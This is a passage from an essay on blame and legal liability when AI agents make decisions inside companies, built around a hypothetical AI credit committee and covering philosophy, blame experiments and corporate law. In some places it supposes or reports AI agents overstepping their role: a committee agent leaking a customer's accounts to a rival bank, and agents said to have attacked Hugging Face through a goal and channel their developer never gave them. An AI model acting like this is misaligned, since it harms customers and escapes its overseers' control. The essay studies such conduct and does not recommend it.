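- **Designing.** They set up the organisation or its rules.

He describes the same roles for AI systems. Operators enact what a system does, owners, providers and regulators authorise it, and manufacturers and software designers design it. Applied to the baker's loan, the roles give roughly the following result:

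| Role | Who may deserve blame if people vote | Who may deserve blame if AI agents vote |
|---|---|---|
| Enacting | The officers, for not comparing their doubts | Nobody, if software also sends the money |
| Authorising | The board, for adopting the voting rule without a check | The board, for the same omission and for removing officers who might have noticed the problem |
| Designing | Whoever wrote the rule | Whoever wrote the rule, and the models' developers if they ignored a relevant defect |

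The human officers deserve little blame. Each gave an honest opinion on every requirement, and each opposed the loan. At most, they should have asked how the others had voted. The board may deserve more blame, because philosophers described this kind of result long ago and a check would have taken little effort. But its fault is carelessness about the procedure. Nobody was reckless about this particular baker, so the blame for treating the baker recklessly remains unassigned.

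When AI agents vote instead of officers, the officers' share of responsibility disappears unless the agents can bear it, though some may pass to the board. Three officers might have talked about the bakery over lunch and discovered that they all opposed the loan. By replacing them, the board removed this informal safeguard and took on a duty to provide another. The developers are harder to blame, because all three of their models also opposed the loan.

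Now suppose the board did provide a safeguard. It tested the committee on a thousand past applications and installed software to flag any loan that every member opposed, but the software failed that day because of a fault nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The people would then deserve almost no blame, whereas a single lender with the same information would still have been reckless. This is probably as close as the lending company comes to a pure responsibility gap.

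The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that such gaps are unavoidable with learning machines, because their makers and operators cannot predict what they will do. List doubts that unpredictability alone excuses anyone. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, gives a good reason for this doubt: someone who chooses to use equipment that she knows is dangerous and acts at random can be responsible for the harm it does, even though she could not predict it. Similarly, the lending company's board was at fault because it could have predicted loans like the baker's, even if it did not predict that particular one.

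List also points out that humans' attitudes determine a company's attitudes but not an AI system's, which its designers only influence. When AI agents fill the committee, people are therefore one step further from its decisions than the officers were.

Two burglars who rob a house together can each be fully to blame for the burglary. Since blame is not a fixed amount to be divided up, adding up people's shares is not a reliable way to measure a responsibility gap. It seems better to ask whether anyone is at fault for the feature that made the act seriously wrong. For the baker's loan, that feature is the decision to go ahead despite three separate doubts, and only the company made that decision.

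### Whether the company can bear the rest

In the ferry case, List proposes holding the company itself responsible, with sanctions on its assets or its permission to operate. This remedy also suits the baker's loan well, because the company had all three doubts on record and could have combined them. But the remedy works only if the company is fit to be held responsible, which is uncertain when machines do most of its work.

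Storrs-Fox proposes that AI agents should act only as members of mixed groups. This extends the remedy to machines, because what an AI agent does as a member is also the group's action. His proposal depends on humans playing an appropriate part in that action. The lending company may meet this condition if its directors could have changed how the committee handled unanimous doubts.

Responsibility is harder to assign when an AI agent acts outside its role. Suppose one of the agents on the committee sends the baker's accounts to a rival bank in exchange for useful data. If a human officer did this for her own purposes, the leak would be her act, and the company would at most be to blame for supervising her badly. If we treat the AI agent the same way, the leak is the act of an agent that cannot be responsible, so there is again a responsibility gap. Companies are especially likely to face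 such gaps because unplanned behaviour is the hardest for them to prevent. A company could agree in advance to accept liability for everything its AI agents do. This would ensure that somebody pays, but it would not make the company blameworthy for a leak it had taken every reasonable step to prevent.

Isaac Taylor of Stockholm University is more sceptical. In *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he considers several philosophical models of collective responsibility and finds that they will be of limited use in filling the gap. Some do not apply to the use of AI. Others do, but the responsibility they establish is not enough to remove the problems that people associate with nobody being responsible.

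The first part of his conclusion is plausible for models that require a shared intention. According to Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, in *Moral Responsibility in Complex Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, most frameworks require that all members of a collective see themselves as members, intend to cause the outcome as that collective, and contribute to it. A gang of burglars would meet these conditions. The baker's loan fails the second condition even with three human officers, because none of them intended it. However, List's account does not require members to intend what the company does, only that the company forms its own judgments and meets the conditions for being held responsible. A failure of the shared-intention models therefore does not rule out corporate responsibility.

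The second part of Taylor's conclusion depends on what the drawbacks are. Nyholm describes one that the philosopher John Danaher calls a "retribution gap". People who are harmed often want to punish an individual, but when a robot did the harm, there may be no individual who deserves punishment. A fine on the lending company would not satisfy a baker who wants a person to suffer for the loss of her home. But it could pay for another home, and the company could explain what went wrong and change its voting rule. Holding the corporation responsible therefore seems much more useful for repair than for retribution.

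Lyreskog and colleagues propose putting less weight on blame. They distinguish responsibility for what has happened from forward-looking responsibility, in which one party owes it to another to bring something about. They think forward-looking responsibility should dominate in systems that combine many humans and machines. The lending company's head of credit could owe it to future applicants to prevent another loan like the baker's, even if she did nothing wrong the first time. This is a sensible way to fix the problem, but it would be a poor substitute for blame if the board had known about the flaw for years, because the baker would then have a legitimate complaint about the past.

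Wood (2024), writing about the military, replies to Taylor that responsibility gaps are much rarer than the debate suggests. He thinks one or more people are almost always obviously responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows from it. The lending company's board made a similar decision when it gave the AI agents their seats.

Wood's point is a useful reminder that machines do not appear in organisations by themselves. But someone can be responsible for a decision without being to blame for its results. A board that tests its committee thoroughly and installs a sound check must still account for using the committee, and perhaps compensate the baker, but it has not been reckless with her home.

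A company's decision to deploy AI may also be less clear-cut than an army's. The lending company replaced its officers one at a time, and its directors may never have voted for an all-AI committee. Even a formal vote can leave responsibility unclear. Suppose the board approves a new AI system if and only if it is accurate, lawful and cheaper than staff. If each of three directors doubts a different requirement, the board can use premise-based voting and approve a system that every director opposes. That decision has the same structure as the baker's loan, so tracing responsibility back to it raises the same problem again.

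### Robots as supervised collaborators

Nyholm agrees with Wood that people worry too much about responsibility gaps, though his reason concerns what happens after deployment. He accepts that automated cars and military robots are agents, but argues that they collaborate with humans who start, supervise and manage what they do, rather than acting independently.

Nyholm reaches this view by distinguishing four kinds of agency, each more demanding than the last. A basic agent pursues a goal in a way that responds to its surroundings. A principled agent also follows rules. A supervised and deferential agent does this under an authority who can stop it or take over. A responsible agent can understand criticism and either defend what it did or change it. He thinks an automated car has the first three kinds of agency, at least in traffic, but not the fourth. An AI agent built on a language model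 can at least write a defence of its vote, so it is harder to decide whether an agent on a credit committee has the fourth kind than it was for cars in 2017.

Supervision alone does not make an action collaborative. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own. If a parent tells her to rake leaves and checks that she does it properly, the two are collaborating, even if the child does most of the work, because the goal is the parent's. Nyholm then imagines an adult who gets a child to help rob a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would step in if necessary. We would clearly hold the adult responsible rather than the child. In the same way, a machine can do most of a job while the people in charge remain responsible for it.

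Two accidents from 2016 show that it may still be hard to say which people are responsible. When one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, Google accepted some responsibility and promised to improve the software. When a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck and killed the man in the car, Tesla said that the customer was always in control and responsible. Nyholm's view can make sense of both responses. If the person in the car is actively supervising it, that person is the responsible partner. If engineers monitor the car and keep updating it to drive as they think it should, they are mainly responsible.

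For harder cases, Nyholm suggests questions rather than a formula: who supervises the machine, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands broadly how it works. Ownership and people's roles matter too. At the lending company, the answers identify different people. The board can remove the AI agents and sets the goals they follow. The head of credit is best placed to see the pattern of their decisions. The developer understands the models best but may never see a loan application. The questions help identify who should be held responsible, but they don't determine how much blame each person deserves.

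Another difference is that the adult wants the bank robbery to happen, whereas the lending company's board did not want to make the baker a reckless loan. A better comparison might be a parent who gives a child clear instructions for raking leaves and keeps an eye on her, but the child still knocks over a neighbour's statue. The parent should apologise and pay for the statue, but we would not call the parent a vandal. When nobody intended the harm, the fact that someone was supervising seems to be a better reason to make them answer for it than to blame them.

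Nyholm concedes that real gaps in responsibility could appear if people lost control of advanced robots that no longer collaborated with them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face come close to this, since they pursued a goal that OpenAI had not given them and used a channel it had not meant them to have. But OpenAI had started all of them. Describing the agents as OpenAI's collaborators would not settle how far it was to blame for the attack, because that depends on what it could have foreseen and prevented.

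### Whether the machines bear a share

Some philosophers have thought that a machine that could not be responsible by itself might still share in the responsibility of a group, such as a company. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* argues against the idea that hybrids of humans and robots can be responsible. Someone who is not convinced still needs a positive reason to give machines a share of responsibility, and Hakli and Mäkelä consider the three common reasons invalid.

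One argument for holding AI agents partly responsible is that the relevant capacities come in degrees, so an agent with some knowledge and some control should have some responsibility. But having some of the capacities does not make up for lacking another. On a scale from 0 to 1, an AI agent might score 0 for moral judgment and 0.9 for both knowledge and control. Its average would be 0.6, but its responsibility should be zero if each capacity is necessary. Similarly, we do not partly blame a well-trained dog for biting a visitor. The argument is better if the agent has some moral judgment, since we do hold older children partly responsible. But then the agent's own capacities justify its share of responsibility, and it would keep that share if it left the group.

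A second argument is that if the board and the developers deserve only part of the blame for the baker's loan, the AI agents must deserve the rest. But as List warns with the example of the hurricane, something can cause harm without being a possible target of blame. The argument also assumes that the shares of blame must add up to a fixed total. If a storm and a negligent builder together cause a dam to burst, the builder may deserve less blame than if it had burst in calm weather, but the storm is not to blame for the difference.

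The remaining argument, from extended agency, does not show that a machine has a share of responsibility. A human and a machine may together do something that neither could do alone, and Hanson holds that responsibility belongs to the whole extended agency. This might seem to give each part a share, but parts often lack the properties of the whole. A committee can form a quorum, though no single member can, and a driver with a navigation app can be responsible for speeding without the app bearing any of the responsibility. Telakivi and colleagues consider how such devices affect their users. An AI extender can widen what someone can do as an agent, or it can undermine her autonomy and reduce her responsibility. That reduction does not show that the device has acquired the responsibility she lost.

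These objections show only that the arguments fail. A machine that met List's three conditions would be responsible for its vote just as an officer is, and membership might then affect its share of the responsibility. Until a machine meets them, it seems more accurate to say that the AI agents helped cause the baker's loss but are not to blame for it. Their causal role still matters because somebody has to know which agents to retrain or remove.

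### How people assign blame in experiments

Ordinary people do not necessarily divide blame as these arguments suggest. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* reports four experiments with 1,801 participants from an online panel. Participants read about an employee who processed bank loans with either an AI system or a colleague. An investigation then found that the team had made a mistake, but did not indicate which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two on sliders from 0 to 100, where higher numbers meant more responsibility for the employee. In some experiments, they imagined being the employee.

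| Experiment (participants) | Employee | Mistake | Responsibility with an AI teammate | Responsibility with a human teammate | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302) | Oneself | Discrimination | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
| 2 (602) | Someone else | Falsified client finances | 65 | 51 | 0.71 |
| 2 (602) | Someone else | Wrong file numbers | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
| 3 (296) | Oneself | Loans that clients could not repay | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
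| 4 (601) | Someone else | Discrimination | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |
| 4 (601) | Oneself | Discrimination | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |

The effect size d is the difference between the two averages, measured in standard deviations (the typical spread of the answers). The employee received more responsibility with an AI teammate than with a human one in every comparison, and the seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference. In the first experiment, however, participants with an AI teammate put slightly less than half of the responsibility on themselves.

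In the second experiment, participants saw the employee as freer to act independently than the AI system, and this difference statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which the employee's responsibility rose on average. The fourth experiment tested whether people spared the AI system because they thought it had less of a mind. They did think it had less of a mind, but this did not explain how they assigned responsibility.

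The researchers did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publicly commit to their analyses in advance. They also acknowledge that they used only imaginary bank cases and measured what people said, not what they would do. More importantly here, the slider made participants divide all responsibility between two teammates, so they could not say that neither was responsible, or that the bank was. The experiments therefore cannot show whether people perceive a responsibility gap.

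In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked participants to rate each agent on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they did not have to divide responsibility between the agents. In the stories they read, a human and an AI system both contribute to the hacking of bank accounts. In the first of five studies, a user tells the AI system to make money, and the system decides by itself to hack. The 50 participants gave the AI system an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. They also rated the AI system as much more of a cause, at 80 compared with 42.

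The next two studies varied who gave the instruction and who did the hacking. Roughly 50 to 90 people read each version. The effect size in the table is the average difference between the two ratings divided by the spread of those differences.

| What happens in the story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI system | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human orders the hacking and the AI system does it | 87 | 47 | 0.96 |
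| The AI system orders the hacking and the human does it | 87 | 57 | 0.73 |
| The human asks for money and the AI system chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | 0.48 |
| The AI system asks for money and the human chooses to hack | 94 | 26 | 1.80 |

When the human and the AI system both knowingly took part in the hacking, participants blamed the human more, whichever of them gave the order. When only one of them chose to hack, participants blamed that one more, but they judged a human who made the choice more harshly than an AI system that did. In another version, giving the AI system more independence by letting it choose the goal of gaining power as well as the means hardly changed the ratings.

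The stories in the loan experiments did not say who had made the mistake, whereas Carro and Lagnado told participants exactly what each agent did. This difference may explain the apparent conflict between the results. People may assume that the human was in charge when they know little about what happened, and still blame an AI system when they learn that it chose to break the law. Both papers suggest that perceived autonomy is important in how people assign blame.

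In the fourth study, Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had either skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Participants saw the developer as a major cause, even though it was far removed from the hacking. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings, even though this version of the story also said that the user had left the AI system unsupervised. The drop was clearest when the system had chosen to hack. The system's own ratings hardly changed.

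The fifth study described the AI system as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, the blame assigned to the user fell from 50 to 28, though the user had done the same thing. A company might exploit this by describing its credit committee as a long chain of separate models rather than as one system, so that its directors seem less to blame.

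Findings like these can show who is likely to be blamed. If people tend to blame the employee when they do not know what happened, a bank should keep records of who could override whom, so that an employee is not blamed for a decision she could not affect. The findings may also be relevant in court because, as Carro and Lagnado note, legal decisions about causation often rely on common sense.

These experiments cannot show who is in fact responsible. According to the loan study, participants should have split responsibility evenly, since they had no reason to favour either teammate. That is true only if an AI system is as suitable a target of blame as a person. On Storrs-Fox's view it is not, so participants who gave the human more than half of the responsibility may have been closer to the truth, though the human may also have done nothing wrong. For the same reason, people who blame a human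 more harshly than an AI system that did the same thing are not necessarily biased. In Carro and Lagnado's experiment, participants blamed the user less when the AI system was split into two parts. This is harder to defend, because the number of parts has no obvious bearing on what the user should have done. Experiments can therefore give us a reason to distrust an intuition only when we have a separate argument that whatever triggers it is morally irrelevant.

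Neither set of experiments tested the idea that a company is responsible for what its human and AI members do together. Researchers could test it with the baker's loan by asking participants to rate separately how responsible the company, the board, the developers and each committee member are. They would tell half the participants that the committee members were people and the other half that the members were AI agents. If participants gave the company high ratings and everyone else low ones in both versions, that would suggest that ordinary people already treat a company as an agent that can be to blame when its members are not.

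## How law and regulation treat corporations that act through machines

A lawyer for the refused bakers would have to turn their complaint into a legal claim. Many legal wrongs, such as fraud and intentional discrimination, require that the wrongdoer intended something, knew it or was reckless about it. Courts apply these rules to companies too, so they need a way to determine what a company intended or knew. They developed most of their methods when people made all of a company's decisions, but no person voted on any of the all-AI credit committee's refusals.

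### Senior officers, pooled knowledge and programmers

English courts have traditionally used the identification principle, under which a company's state of mind is that of the few people who form its "directing mind and will", usually the board. Bant and Faugno (2024), in *Corporate Culture and Systems Intentionality*, argue that this principle works for small, hierarchical firms but fails for large ones, where many employees and departments each hold part of the relevant knowledge. Later rules let courts look beyond this small group. In a 1995 case about an investment company called Meridian, the Privy Council asked who was responsible for the decision for the purposes of the rule at issue. Several Australian statutes give a company the state of mind of whichever employee or agent did the act. A 2023 British statute makes a company guilty of an economic crime if a senior manager commits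 it while acting within their authority.

All of these rules require that some person had the guilty state of mind. If the lending company's directors never asked how the committee treated the district, there may be no such person. Bant and Faugno add that the rules reward boards for not knowing what goes on below them. Replacing the loan officers with AI agents removes the other people who might have known.

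Some American courts have instead added up what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The law required the bank to report cash withdrawals above that amount, and it had not reported these. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew, and the appeal court upheld the conviction. English judges refused to add up individual faults in the case over the sinking of the Herald of Free Enterprise.

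Adding up employees' knowledge can show that a company knew something, but it is much less useful for showing what the company intended, because several innocent intentions do not add up to a guilty one. It also cannot work when the committee has no employees. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch* quotes the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, who proposes that the law should sometimes treat companies as if they "know" the information on their servers and "intend" what their automated systems decide. The law could then treat the lending company as knowing, from its own records, that it was refusing almost the whole district. But it would be unreasonable to treat a company as knowing the contents of every unopened email it stores, so the law would have to specify when the rule applies. One could limit the rule to information that the company uses in its decisions or could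 easily have checked, which would bring it close to List's condition of reasonable access to information.

Another method is to look to the person who wrote the software. *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, concerned trades that two companies' computers had made without human involvement. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with its own program. In April 2017, an error at Quoine left the exchange with hardly any orders. B2C2's program then offered its fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange's software accepted on behalf of other customers. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

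Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The court held that when a program does only what it was coded to do, what matters is what its programmer knew between writing it and the formation of the contract. B2C2's programmer had not known that anyone would trade at that price by mistake, so B2C2 won. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked whether a reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

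The majority's test is much less useful for AI agents that learn. No programmer told the lending company's agents to treat the district as a warning sign, and if three developers each supplied one agent, no programmer knew what the three would do together. The trial judge in *Quoine* had left open how the law should deal with a computer that could be said to have a mind of its own. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) describes "machine intent" in contract law as a fiction and discusses basing criminal guilt on recklessness in deploying the machine. Mance's approach would be easier to apply to the credit committee, because a court can ask what a competent lender would have concluded from a 90% refusal rate without finding anyone who saw it.

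### Reading intention from a company's systems

The Australian legal scholar Elise Bant proposes looking for a company's state of mind in its systems, policies and practices, an approach she calls "systems intentionality". People use recipes, maps and notes to help them remember and decide. A company has no natural memory, so it has to rely on such systems to act consistently as its staff come and go. In *Catching the corporate conscience*, Bant argues that because people design systems to achieve something, a company's systems both reveal and embody its intentions. A court therefore doesn't have to infer what some individual was thinking. The argument still applies when automated processes replace all the people in a system.

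Bant's example is AMP, an Australian financial company. From 2015 to 2019, its automated systems charged dead customers for life insurance and financial advice. Directors of large Australian banks had explained similar charges as carelessness or administrative errors. Bant answers in stages:

1. The systems deducted fees continuously, as AMP had set them up to do, so the deductions were deliberate.
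2. AMP knew that its customers were human and would die, and that it had no right to charge them afterwards.
3. It had no working mechanism for stopping the charges or finding the errors.
4. It kept the systems running after it learned of the problem.

She concludes that AMP's conduct could count as reckless and dishonest, whatever any employee thought.

The last stage is the strongest evidence that AMP decided to take dead people's money, because carelessness is not a good explanation for carrying on after it learned of the problem. Before then, the lack of a check fits carelessness as well as it fits such a decision. Bant suggests that a missing safeguard can itself reflect a decision not to care about the result, but companies can also forget to add one.

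The lending company's refusals can be judged in the same way. The agents' learned preference against a district is weak evidence of what the company intended when it installed them. But if the company receives a report of the refusal rates and changes nothing, from then on its system includes a pattern of unfair refusals that the company knows about and has chosen to keep.

Bant's approach also gives a court a way to assess the loan that every committee member opposed. She quotes an Australian judge who thought it easier to find unconscionable conduct if the bad outcome was intended, or was predictable or recurrent enough to call for steps to prevent it. Suppose, as before, that members are independent and right 80% of the time, and that the requirements are independent and each met half the time. A given member then has an 8% chance of being the only one to doubt a given requirement. There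 are six ways to match each member to a different requirement, so the voting rule approves a loan that everyone opposes in 6 × 0.08³, or about 0.3%, of cases. A company with 10,000 applications a year should expect about 31 such loans, and could have calculated this before it adopted the rule.

The approach has support from Australia's highest court. *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024) concerned a training college whose students paid with government loans. Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability* explains that the college had removed two controls that reduced a known risk of exploiting students. All seven judges found the college's conduct unconscionable and held its chief executive liable as an accessory. According to Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, Justice Gordon wrote that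 corporations "think" and act through systems. Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, reports that two other judges supported her reasoning and that a fourth, Justice Edelman, developed a related approach. Cheong also argues that English courts are already moving in this direction without saying so.

Pursuit's *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* predicts that the ruling will extend to wrongdoing through AI. That seems likely, but in that case people had removed the college's controls, and the court did not have to decide what it could infer about a company from a learning system the company uses. Bant would apply the approach to governments as well. In *Rethinking Public Responsibility*, she discusses the automation of core public functions, where asking what a minister or official had in mind is less and less informative.

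### Vicarious liability and employed algorithms

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The American version, *respondeat superior*, also attributes employees' mental states to the company. Bant and Faugno object that this separates liability from blame, since a good company may be liable because of one bad employee, and a bad one may escape liability if nobody can find the individual wrongdoer.

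Diamantis argues on Oxford Law Blogs (2019) that the doctrine fails for machines because algorithms are not employees and have no mental states of their own in law, so there is nothing to attribute to the company. *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), also by Diamantis, warns that companies will become increasingly immune to liability as they transfer decisions, such as who gets a loan, from employees to algorithms.

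This warning applies mainly to wrongs that involve a mental state. As Bant explains, two Australian judges pointed out in 2023 that lawyers use "vicarious liability" to mean several things. It can mean that a company is liable for another party's wrong, which is hard to apply to a machine that cannot commit a legal wrong. It can also mean that the law treats another party's act as the company's own, making the company directly liable. The law could treat a payment sent by a machine as the company's act in this second sense, without any claim about what the machine intended.

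Negligence is another possible basis for liability, because courts judge it by comparing what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done. A referee suggested to List that an AI agent could therefore be legally unreasonable even if it didn't understand moral reasons, and that its owner could be liable. In a small Canadian case with a similar result, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation.

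For wrongs that do involve a mental state, Diamantis proposed a more general solution in *Employed Algorithms* (2023). A company "employs" an algorithm if it substantially controls the algorithm and substantially benefits from it. If an employed algorithm causes harm, the company should be liable just as if a human employee had done the same thing. The lending company meets this test for its three AI agents because it sets their goals, can remove them and profits from the loans. A developer that can update the agents at any time and earns a fee for each decision might employ them too.

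The proposal determines only who pays, so it avoids the question of whether a machine can be blamed. But a court would still have to decide what an employed algorithm "intended" when intent is part of the wrong. Resubmitting refused applications with a different address could show that the district affected the decisions, but not whether the agent targeted the people who live there or had merely learned a bad way of predicting repayment. A human officer with the same habit might raise the same doubt, but she could at least testify about her reasons.

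Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Human–algorithm hybrids as (quasi-)organizations?*, argue that models of individual accountability fail when the actions of humans and algorithms are so closely intertwined that nobody can trace the result to either. In such cases, they argue, the law should consider whether the association of humans and algorithms has the properties of an organisation and can be treated as a collective actor. Its accountability might be centralised in one body or distributed among the participants.

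This theory adds little in the case of the credit committee, because the committee belongs to a company that a baker can already sue. It would be more useful if a bank, a software firm and a data broker made loans together through a shared system without forming a company. A court that treated them as a quasi-organisation could order compensation from a common fund or from each of them, without first establishing whose contribution caused a particular refusal. But deciding who belongs to the group would be difficult. If everyone who contributed data counts as a participant, people with no say in the decisions may have to pay compensation for them.

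### A company with no human members

So far there has always been a company with people behind it. The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern argues that existing law already allows one with nobody behind it. He uses the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible American form of business whose owners are called "members". This is a different sense of the word from membership of a group agent: an AI agent with a vote may belong to the group agent even if it is not a member of the LLC. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps:

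1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement, the contract that governs it, under which it does whatever a certain autonomous system decides.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC any equipment and intellectual property that the system needs.
4. The founder withdraws.

The LLC now has no members, and its operating agreement gives legal effect to the system's decisions. Through the LLC, the system can in practice own property, make contracts, and bring and defend lawsuits. Even a simple, unintelligent program that sells cloud storage would do, although it would need some arrangement for hiring a lawyer, or it would lose any lawsuit by default. As Bayern (2021) puts it, "a contract" can in effect act as a legal entity.

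Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic, argues that courts would not accept the last step, because statutes define an LLC in terms that assume it has members. New York's statute, for example, refers to an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that definitions do not override a statute's operative rules, and that several states explicitly allow an LLC to exist without members for a time. Under the uniform act that many states have used as a model, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, but he reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change. Even a dissolved LLC continues to exist while somebody winds up its affairs, which can take years.

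Scherer also regards the result as absurd. Bayern responds with a hypothetical in which a robot controls an LLC that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the LLC. If a court undid the arrangement, it would have to decide whether the seller should get the house back and also keep the money, and it is unclear what wrong the neighbours could claim. The example is a good reason to hesitate before cancelling past transactions, but a weaker reason to let the LLC make new ones, since a court could protect the sale and still order the company to find a human member or close.

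Founders who are unsure about the last step can instead create two LLCs that own each other and then withdraw from both, or leave human members in place with no practical power. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 scattered members whose operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change. If the founder pays 20 of them to promise always to vote no, at most 980 can vote yes, so no change can pass. He adds that only one state would have to accept such arrangements, because other states generally govern a company's internal affairs by the law of the state where it was formed.

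Bayern makes a good case that the statutes leave room for such companies, but he doesn't discuss there whether they are desirable. Another scholar, Lynn LoPucki, thinks the survival of the human race may depend on rejecting his premises. More ordinary worries are that a memberless lender has no shareholders who would have reason to demand better behaviour if it were fined, and that limited liability normally lets its victims claim compensation only from what the LLC itself owns.

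Rules that require human directors do not prevent this. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, meaning a human, and German law requires the same for the management board of a stock corporation. Kazakhstan has a similar rule, although its sovereign wealth fund gave an AI system a board seat. But LLCs don't need a board of directors. The Wyoming Secretary of State's *Wyoming Limited Liability Company Act and Close LLC Supplement* (2021) defines both a manager and a member as a "person", and Bayern notes that one company can manage or own another. An AI agent can take either position in its own name only if the law counts it as a person, but a company that follows the agent's instructions may be able to do so.

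### Organisations run by code

Courts have already dealt with organisations that, according to their founders, were run by software. In a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, people who hold digital tokens vote on proposals, and programs on a blockchain carry out the results. Many DAOs never registered as companies.

Ooki DAO ran a trading platform that its founders had handed over to token holders, partly in the hope of putting it beyond the reach of regulators. In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator, sued the DAO for operating illegally. The DAO had no office where the commission could deliver the papers, so the commission used the DAO's online help chat and discussion forum. A federal judge in California accepted this and ruled that the commission could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group of people acting together for a common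 purpose. Nobody came to court to defend the DAO, and in June 2023 the judge ordered it to pay a $643,542 penalty and shut down its website.

The case against Lido DAO went further, with claims against its investors as well. Lido lets people pool cryptocurrency to earn rewards. A man who had lost money on its tokens sued it and four investment firms. In November 2024 another federal judge in California held that his allegations, if true, would make Lido a general partnership, whose partners can be personally liable for its debts. The judge let the claims proceed against three of the firms, which had allegedly taken part in running Lido, and dismissed those against the fourth. He did not accept that Lido was merely autonomous software, because people had allegedly made its decisions.

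Both judges found a group of people behind the code and applied existing legal categories to that group, without treating the software as a legal person. If AI agents held all the voting tokens on their own account, a court could not take this approach, because there would be no human partners. It would probably turn to whoever had created or funded the agents. Bayern's founder is better protected from liability than Lido's investors because a registered LLC is already a separate legal person.

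### List's proposal and Da Silva's reply

List argues that regulators should decide in advance whether powerful group agents may operate in high-stakes settings, such as finance, medicine and war, and allow only those organised in a way that makes them fit to be held responsible. For autonomous AI systems, he proposes that either the system itself must be fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives must take on full responsibility for it. Assets or insurance should back the arrangement so that victims can be compensated.

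List wants to prevent anyone from escaping liability for a risky decision by saying "the algorithm did it". He also recommends an "ethical black box", an idea from Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, which would record an AI system's internal states, like an aircraft's flight recorder. Where nobody can yet build a responsible AI system, he suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for harm even if they were not at fault. He expects this to encourage safer systems.

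In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, the legal scholar Michael Da Silva rejects both halves of the condition. He argues that requiring AI systems to be moral is too onerous, because such systems may be impossible to build and useful systems may never qualify. Doctors misdiagnose and injure many patients. If a medical AI system with no moral judgment made fewer such errors, banning it would lead to more deaths. Regulators could still monitor the system and withdraw it if it became dangerous.

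Da Silva objects that transferring liability repeats the problem it was meant to solve. List recognises AI systems as agents partly because it is unfair to hold people responsible for more than they did, but strict liability makes someone fully liable who, by assumption, is not fully responsible. Da Silva adds that nobody is an obvious candidate to bear the liability. A company's members constitute it, and some of them have agreed to answer for it, but an AI system has only designers, owners and users, who may be unable to predict or supervise how it changes. The most plausible version of the transfer makes a company liable for what its products and tools do. This is ordinary corporate liability, so he thinks AI needs no special rule.

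He proposes no-fault insurance instead. A fund for medical AI, for example, could compensate everyone these systems injure without holding anyone liable. He says one workable example is enough to show that List's condition should not cover every high-stakes setting.

The unfairness objection is persuasive for an engineer or a hospital that did everything it could. It is weaker for the lending company, which chose to use AI agents expecting to profit from them and could include the cost of compensation in its loan prices. Paying compensation also does not imply guilt. Insurance would help a baker who lost her home, but a flat premium would give the company little reason to fix its voting rule, so the premium would have to rise with the harm each company causes.

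Da Silva seems right that List's transfer adds little when an ordinary company uses the AI system. It would matter for Bayern's memberless LLC, where nobody has agreed to be responsible for the company. A regulator who followed List could refuse to let a memberless lender operate until it had enough assets or insurance, or a human representative who accepted liability.

### What recent statutes and lawsuits do

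Legislators have not adopted List's condition as a general rule, but some recent laws cover parts of it. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is the closest to his slogan. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still raise other defences, including arguments about causation and foreseeability.

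AB 316 therefore removes one defense without transferring responsibility. A baker in California would still have to prove that the lending company was negligent or had broken some other rule. If the company's software for catching unanimously opposed loans had failed, the company could argue that the failure was unforeseeable, and it might win. Under List's strict liability, it would have to pay even if the failure was unforeseeable.

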